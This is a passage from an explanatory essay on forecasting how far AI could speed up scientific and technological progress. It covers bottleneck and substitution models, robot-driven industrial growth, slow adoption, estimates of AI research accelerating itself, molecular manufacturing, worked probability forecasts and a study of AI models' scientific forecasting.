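where *C* is cognitive effort and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *P* stays fixed, *C* has to rise by somewhat less than 10,000-fold instead of 600-fold. They round this up to 10,000, which is still only a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

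This calculation relies on a formula with no ceiling. However few laboratories there are, enough thinking can always make up for them. The bottleneck formula makes the opposite assumption. Both are special cases of a function that economists often use,

*R* = (0.7*C*^*ρ* + 0.3*P*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *R* is effective research effort. The number 1/(1 − *ρ*), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As it approaches 1, the function turns into MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. At 0.5, with *P* fixed at 1, it becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.7/*C*), which is the bottleneck formula with *s* = 0.7.

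The table gives the increase in effective research effort if AI multiplies cognitive effort and nobody adds any laboratories.

| Elasticity of substitution | Cognitive effort × 2 | × 100 | × 10,000 | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 1.6 | 25 | 630 | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 14 | 53 | 123 |
| 0.5 (bottleneck formula) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A century of progress in a decade takes about 600. With an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of thinking would be enough by itself. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress would start at about 2.5 times today's pace, then slow as ideas became harder to find.

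MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could get much more out of existing laboratories by designing better experiments, reanalysing old data and replacing some experiments with simulations. They also point out that average progress across fields could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, as long as mathematics, computing and similar fields advanced rapidly.

In a footnote, they test a less favourable formula, in which the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort. Under this formula, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, though, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once that difficulty is added back.

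### Weak links

Economists have long known of a problem with appealing to average progress. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and it often shrinks as a share of the economy. American farms now account for less than 1 per cent of national output, although they produce far more food than they did a century ago. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

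The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, summarises several of his models. In 2017 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones found that automating research could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that hard-to-improve sectors would hold it back. In 2026 he and Christopher Tonetti modelled an economy in which AI can take over tasks in both production and research. If tasks cannot easily replace one another, the ones that still need people, which he calls weak links, slow everything down.

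In a 2026 model by the AI forecaster Tom Davidson and three economists, by contrast, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The bottleneck formula illustrates how this might happen. If AI makes half of all work instantaneous, the whole goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The step from 90 to 99 per cent speeds work up tenfold, as much as all the automation before it. An economy with many bottlenecks could change little for years and then change very quickly, if AI eventually took over nearly all of the remaining tasks.

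The growth rate depends heavily on how long those last tasks take. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a case where full automation multiplies the world's output by 100. Over a century, that would mean average growth of about 4.7 per cent a year, which some countries have managed without AI, while over ten years it would mean 58 per cent a year. The paper judges it unlikely that automation will be slow enough to prevent explosive growth, though it was written before anyone could observe AI agents at work.

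### Robots that build robots

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of laboratories and equipment, but AI could help build more. Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who work at Forethought, call the result an industrial explosion. At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over physical work, including making more robots.

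They estimate that the number of robots might at first double about once a year. One of their reasons is that factories already produce the value of their own buildings and machines in about two years, and AI could run them better. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with buildings and machines worth $5.4 trillion. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same general argument. In their example, a factory takes two years to build another like itself and three-quarters of factories do nothing else, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

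This matters most if thinking is a poor substitute for equipment. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 600-fold increase in research effort requires about 180 times as much physical labour and equipment, or seven and a half doublings. That growth would take seven or eight years at one doubling a year, but nearly nineteen at MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower rate.

The doublings could also get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take 3 years, the next three 1.5, the next three 0.75, and so on, so the total never reaches 6 years. Growth would hit the limits of land and sunlight first, but the example shows how Davidson and Hadshar can start with ordinary factories and arrive at doubling times of days or weeks.

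The main doubt is about the early doublings. Copying a factory takes more than producing a factory's worth of goods, because its suppliers, mines and power stations have to double as well. Robots also need much better hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. More robots could run more experiments at once, but they could not make any single experiment finish sooner. Cell cultures, for example, would take just as long to grow.

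### Slow diffusion

After an invention works, people still have to adopt it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take a long time for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of technological progress. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, has examples from legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent advances in AI are inventions and diffusion has hardly begun.

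Electricity is a good precedent. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little until the 1920s. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

The precedent is weaker for some technologies. Amodei observes that doctors usually take up new drugs once regulators have approved them. AI could also do some of the adoption work itself, for example by rewriting a firm's software, and new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start.

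Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast something different from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as predicting slow "economic and societal impacts", while MacAskill and Moorhouse predict fast technological progress. Both could be right if researchers developed a century's worth of inventions in ten years and the public then took forty years to adopt them. The two forecasts conflict more directly if slow adoption also slows research, either because laboratories are slow to change how they work or because AI companies earn too little to pay for more computers.

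### Does AI research speed itself up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both adoption and research. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These results are consistent with slow diffusion, but they are weak evidence about the pace of discovery because most firms do little research.

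The best evidence on discovery comes from AI companies, which use AI heavily in their own research. In surveys, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff said about 4 times. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change behind this increase, from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write and edit whole files.

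These figures probably overstate the effect on research. Writing more code does not lead to proportionally more discoveries, and people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On past trends, making AI algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises the best models' scores by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research *x* per cent more productive, this raises research effort by 0.065*x* per cent. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes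 algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. The first improvement of 1 per cent therefore leads to another of 0.065*x* per cent. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the second improvement is larger than the first, which requires *x* to be more than about 15.

Even Anthropic's fourfold figure gives less than that. The company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent a point. The lower survey figures give 2 to 4 per cent a point.

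The arithmetic is the same as in Szilard's chain reaction. At 9 per cent a point, each improvement leads to another that is a little under 0.6 times as large, so *k* is below 1. An outside improvement of 1 per cent grows to a little over 2 per cent in total and then stops. On these figures, AI research speeds itself up, but not enough to keep accelerating unless its inputs also grow.

The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. It averages over 16 points, but the most recent models may have helped much more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than algorithms are improving, each extra unit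 of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, employs two of the paper's authors. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of better AI systems on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the paper's model. It lists several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power for experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

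Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely, at least at first, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Progress in messier fields could remain slow. Political resistance might also slow progress, as local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

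### Can thinking replace experiments?

Most of these authors agree that AI will make thinking much cheaper, but they disagree about how far more thinking can replace the slow parts of the process. Jones sees the slow parts as the tasks that are hard to automate, while Narayanan and Kapoor see them as mainly organisations and habits. Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their main calculation that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

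The elasticity of substitution is therefore the number to measure, but we can learn little about it from present data. If AI has only doubled the cognitive effort in a laboratory, research effort should have grown by a factor of 1.6 where thinking substitutes well for experiments and 1.5 where it substitutes badly (first column of the table). No survey could detect that difference. At a hundred times the cognitive effort, the factors would be 25 and 3.3, and the difference would be obvious.

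AI companies may be the first to reach such levels, because they can run very large numbers of AI researchers while holding the computing power for experiments fixed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, have tried to estimate how well researchers and experimental computing substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

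A result from AI research might not carry over to medicine, where experiments involve living people. The most useful figures for medicine would be how long AI-designed drugs spend in trials and what share succeed. Currently, about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same clinics could deliver five times as many new drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

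## How should a forecaster use the distinction?

How much AI can speed up a technology depends on what is holding that technology back. A forecaster can investigate this in six steps:

1. State the task, including its budget and deadline.
2. Find the binding constraint, the limit that stops progress first.
3. List the premises of the case that the task is impossible, and look for the weakest.
4. Estimate the headroom between the best result so far and the best that physics allows.
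5. Look for a pathway from present technology to the finished product.
6. Choose an explicit assumption about AI, and estimate how long the pathway would take under it.

The forecast is then the product of three probabilities:

A forecaster can estimate the probability that something will be done by a deadline by multiplying three probabilities: that physics permits it, that someone finds a method if physics permits it, and that someone builds it in time once there is a method.

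"Physics permits it" means that people who already knew how to do it could do it within the budget and the deadline. The other two factors cover the time needed to learn how, which Deutsch's dichotomy leaves out.

AI can improve the chances of finding a method and of building it in time, but it cannot change what physics permits. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that physics permits something, no assumption about AI should raise their forecast of its being built above 50 per cent. An AI might discover whether physics permits it, but the forecaster cannot know the answer in advance.

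The formula can mislead people who think of only one method. They will set the chance of finding a method too low, much as Rutherford did when he considered only particle beams.

### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics whether a technology that nobody can yet build could work, and by what steps. Tsiolkovskiy did this for space travel with the rocket equation. Clarke did it in 1945 for communications satellites. A satellite stays above the same point on the equator if it circles the Earth once a day, which fixes its distance from the Earth's centre at

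*r* = (*GMT*²/4π²)^(1/3) ≈ 42,200 km,

where *M* is the Earth's mass and *T* the length of the day. Three such satellites can relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke imagined space stations with crews on board, but the satellites that operators launched from the 1960s needed nobody. His calculation held anyway, because he only had to show that one design would work, and later engineers could choose a better one.

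Epoch AI, which chose both cases because they succeeded, argues that exploratory engineering is easier than most forecasting because it only has to show that a plausible pathway exists, not when anyone will follow it. In July 2026, it proposed adding explicit assumptions about AI to such studies. A researcher would first define a technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself. The researcher would then make an assumption about AI, for example that it can replace any remote worker and needs one H100 chip to run, and estimate how long such AIs would take to develop the technology or what resources they would need.

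Epoch AI prefers this to forecasts of economic growth, because nobody could tell from a hundredfold rise in output whether people had reached the stars or whether AIs could build new weapons. It answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that forecasters don't need to. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the human-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the study shows only which extra abilities they would need.

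### Binder's solar power system

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such a study, Damon Binder's work on energy. In Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), robots and computers do all the work, and the question is how fast a solar power system could then produce more of itself. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day pays back its energy in ten days. If the payback time is *τ*, the system cannot double in less than

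*τ* ln 2 ≈ 0.69*τ*,

even if everything except energy is free.

The silicon panels in today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because manufacturers design them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel, which has to last only one year, is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick with two light-absorbing layers inside. Machines would roll it out on the ground and staple it down, and batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night. The whole system, including a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days.

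That figure assumes that factories use as much energy as they do today. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the payback time would be about 3 days, so better smelters and refineries could shorten it only threefold. Most of the gain over today's panels comes from using less material and accepting a short lifespan.

A payback time of 10 days would allow a doubling every week. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the delay between spending energy and getting the first power back, Binder arrives at 16 days. The doubling time stays below about a month in all his designs, even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

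Some of the parts are unproven. One battery catalyst must last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours, and nobody yet makes this kind of two-layer panel on a large scale. At about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's current power use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than today's known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from sea water and designing panels without caesium.

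He also thinks robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could plausibly hold back the economy more than energy does. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concluded from data on existing American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The doubling time of a few weeks is therefore a lower bound set by energy alone, not a forecast for the economy.

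Binder makes a good case that physics permits such growth and sketches a method, but he does not estimate how likely anyone is to build the system. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the EA Forum similarly objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

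### Drexler and Smalley on molecular manufacturing

Binder leaves out machines that build things molecule by molecule, which Cotra expects soon after superhuman AI. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* includes them as the last stage, after robot factories. Experts have disagreed for decades about whether such machines are possible.

K. Eric Drexler proposed them in the 1980s under the name "molecular assemblers". Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, responded in 2001 with a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle said that tiny robots of this kind would "never" arrive. Smalley argued that a machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.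 He concluded that the job "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men then debated. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in chosen positions, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one set of conditions gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another product. He described a factory with computers and conveyors, but no living cells or roaming robots. Because small parts can move faster, shrinking a machine a million times would let it produce a million times as much for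 its weight. Chemists could start with molecules that assemble themselves, and use those to build machines with more and more control.

Smalley replied that controlling larger molecules would take even more fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, control chemistry precisely, but they need water and cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He knew of no chemistry that could do the same job without water. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. Guiding them would take something very like an enzyme. He had seen no convincing argument that a machine could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He also asked how the machine would detect and correct its own errors.

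Smalley's argument about fingers ruled out one method, which Drexler had not proposed. But Drexler's reply did not show how many products could still be made after engineers abandoned the ones that failed. The main question between them was therefore how many reactions are reliable, which only experiments could answer. Three years later, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the report found that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict and that supporting experiments did not seem to exist, and it called for them to be done.

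In 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported bonding pairs of carbon atoms to prepared spots on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The researchers used upright molecules that each carried one pair. They lowered a flat piece of silicon onto a molecule until its carbon pair bonded to the prepared spot, then pulled the silicon away with the pair attached. They did this at 4 kelvin, without water or enzymes, and with the voltage switched off during the reaction.

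The researchers placed the first pair of carbon atoms where they wanted in 184 of 197 attempts. They placed a second pair beside it in 71 of 73 attempts, and extended the two pairs into four-atom chains in 45 of 49 and 27 of 32 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four steps, which place eight carbon atoms. A product that needed 1,000 steps, each 97 per cent reliable, would come out perfect about once in 17 trillion attempts. Unless the machine could correct its mistakes, the error rate would have to fall below 0.07 per cent a step to give an even chance of a perfect product.

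The same company showed that the design of the molecule matters. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced a germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, though that result is still consistent with an error rate of almost 2 per cent.

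If other laboratories confirm these results, Smalley was wrong that precise mechanical chemistry needs an enzyme-like tool in a liquid. He may still be right that the list of reliable reactions is very short, since the company has demonstrated only a few. AI could help lengthen the list by designing better molecules, but chemists would still have to make and test them. Nobody has come close to building a factory that can copy itself.

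### Three worked forecasts

Suppose a company promises that by 2040 someone in London will be able to send a question to New York and receive a reply within 30 milliseconds. The case against this rests on essentially one premise, that no signal travels faster than light. Light would take at least 36 milliseconds to make the round trip, even straight through the Earth. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance below one in a million, whatever they assume about AI. But the answer depends on how the task is defined. If the customer would accept a reply from a copy of the New York computer in London, the reply could arrive in a millisecond, but it could not reflect anything that had happened in New York during the previous 18 milliseconds.

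The second forecast is that by 2040 two laboratories will confirm a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2024), in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature*, which a journal published in 2025, calculated how high the temperature could go. In the best-understood superconductors, vibrating atoms help electrons to form pairs, and faster vibrations allow higher temperatures. Light atoms with strong bonds vibrate fastest, so the calculation uses the mass of hydrogen and a typical energy for electrons in atoms, 13.6 electronvolts:

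fastest vibration ≈ 13.6 eV × √(electron mass ÷ proton mass) ≈ 0.32 eV.

This energy corresponds to a temperature of about 3,680 kelvin. Superconductivity stops well below that, because a material becomes unstable if its electrons and vibrations affect each other too strongly. Trachenko and colleagues take the highest possible superconducting temperature to be between 0.1 and 0.2 of that figure, or 370 to 740 kelvin. Room temperature is about 293 kelvin, so their bound does not rule out room-temperature superconductivity.

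The bound is only a rough estimate, as those who proposed it partly acknowledge. With the mass of carbon instead of hydrogen, the same formula gives about 1,060 kelvin for the fastest vibration, but the measured figure for diamond is about 2,240. The assumed ratio of superconducting temperature to vibration frequency, 0.1 to 0.2, is also uncertain. *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them* (Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) constructs theoretical models in which the superconducting temperature can be any multiple of the vibration frequency.

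The calculation does not show that a suitable material exists, either. Real materials have heavier atoms and weaker bonds than the calculation assumes, which lowers the limit, and the right kind of solid hydrogen forms only at millions of times atmospheric pressure. The binding constraint is finding a suitable material, if one exists. AI might help a great deal with the search, and testing a candidate could be quick, as it was with LK-99.

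The third forecast is that by 2060 doctors will have a treatment that doubles the healthy human lifespan, so that people who start it at 40 stay healthy until about 130 on average. No known law of nature forbids this, but testing may be the binding constraint. People who started the treatment at 40 in 2030 would be only 70 in 2060, so following them until then could not prove that it works.

Death rates offer a faster test. In rich countries, very roughly 10 per cent of 70-year-olds die within five years, compared with 1 per cent of 40-year-olds. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 40-year-olds, a five-year trial with about a hundred people in each group could probably detect the effect. The trial would not show whether it lasts for decades, so the forecaster has to say in advance what evidence would count.

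The table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. "Strong AI" means that from 2030 a million AI systems can each do research as well as the best human experts, while laboratories and hospitals grow no faster than usual. For the lifespan forecast, a successful trial that measures death rates counts as enough evidence.

| Forecast (illustrative numbers) | Physics permits it | Method found | Built in time | Result |
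|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from New York in 30 ms by 2040 | Under 1 in a million | Any | Any | Under 1 in a million |
| Superconductor by 2040, no strong AI | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Superconductor by 2040, strong AI | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| Doubled healthy lifespan by 2060, no strong AI | 95% | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| Doubled healthy lifespan by 2060, strong AI | 95% | 50% | 50% | 24% |

Strong AI triples the chance of the superconductor, but even a perfect search could not raise it above 50 per cent. For the lifespan forecast, AI also improves the chance of finishing in time, because an earlier discovery leaves more years for trials. A forecaster who thinks strong AI is as likely as not should average the two rows for each technology, which gives 18 per cent for the superconductor and 14 per cent for the lifespan.

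### Can AI models judge what science will achieve?

Forecasters might ask an AI model for these probabilities. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The advances came from leading journals, popular AI papers and benchmark records. The models had to say whether an advance would happen by a certain date, pick the method that achieved it from several options, propose a method of their own, and predict when the result would appear.

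The scores below are for advances after each model's training data ended.

| Task | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 52.6% | 50% by chance, 57% by always answering "no" |
| Which method will work? | 79.2% | 25% by chance |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | No chance level |
| When will it appear? | Half of the predictions at least 4 months late | 26 months for the model with the latest predictions |

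GPT-5.4 was the best model at choosing methods, but it scored only 49.1 per cent on predicting whether an advance would happen. The methods models proposed were often plausible but seldom resembled the ones that succeeded. Given the same background information on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. Wu and colleagues recruited these people after many of the events had happened, but told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also already an old model.

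The yes-or-no scores are weak evidence about whether models can judge feasibility. Many of the false statements were real findings with a detail changed. For example, one question was about whether a method would make opioid painkillers work better in mice without increasing certain side effects, and another was about an altered version of the same result. Answering both correctly depends more on knowing the particular experiment than on a sense of what is possible. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 per cent on advances from before its training data ended, so its low score cannot be due only to the difficulty of predicting future advances.

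The late dates, too, are partly a result of how the questions were chosen, because every date question concerned something that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly expected an advance at some point in the next ten years would look too pessimistic if judged only on advances that came in the first two. But the models were also late on a question about the future. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI uses a computer, was 79.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues asked when it would reach 83 per cent. It did so the following month, and every model had predicted a later date.

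For now, a forecaster has better reason to use AI models to list possible methods than to predict whether or when a method will succeed. Models released since the study may do better, but someone would have to test them on questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

### Planning before the answer is known

Governments and firms often have to choose before anyone knows what AI will make feasible. For example, a government might cut carbon dioxide emissions more slowly in the hope that AI will later make it cheap to remove the gas from the air. Removing it is physically possible, and companies already do so on a small scale. Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from air takes at least 0.44 billion joules, and today's plants use roughly 8 billion, so the energy needed could fall by at most a factor of about 18.

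The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Capturing ten years of emissions with today's methods would take about 3,200 exajoules, roughly five times the energy the world uses in a year. A solar power system like Binder's could supply that in a year once it reached 100 terawatts. Large-scale removal therefore looks feasible if strong AI and capable robots arrive in time.

Whether to rely on it depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that cheap removal arrives in time, *S* what the government saves by waiting, and *L* the extra loss if it waits in vain. Waiting pays on average only if

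(1 − *p*)*L* < *S*, or *p* > 1 − *S*/*L*.

If the loss would be five times the saving, *p* has to be above 80 per cent, and few forecasts that depend on future AI deserve that much confidence. Waiting also does some harm even if removal arrives, because removal cannot bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet. The prospect of better AI is therefore a poor reason to cut emissions more slowly, though it is a good reason to fund research on removal.

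Counting on AI makes more sense when waiting does little harm and is easy to reverse. An archive with a million handwritten pages to transcribe can leave the hardest ones for a few years. AI models can already read many kinds of handwriting, and if they never manage the rest, the staff can still transcribe it. *L* is then hardly larger than *S* in the formula, so even a modest *p* is enough to justify waiting.

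Believing in a limit that isn't there can also be expensive, as IBM found with X-ray lithography. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about chemistry and about which error was worse. Smalley feared that useful research would lose public support because of frightening stories about tiny robots. Drexler thought that false claims of impossibility would leave the United States unprepared, and compared a failure to develop the technology to "unilateral disarmament".

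For a dangerous technology, even a small probability can justify preparing. If preparation costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *H*, it is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* that the technology works is greater than *c*/*H*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably pay for defences against a weapon that it thinks will probably never work, yet refuse to base its climate policy on a technology that it thinks will probably work.
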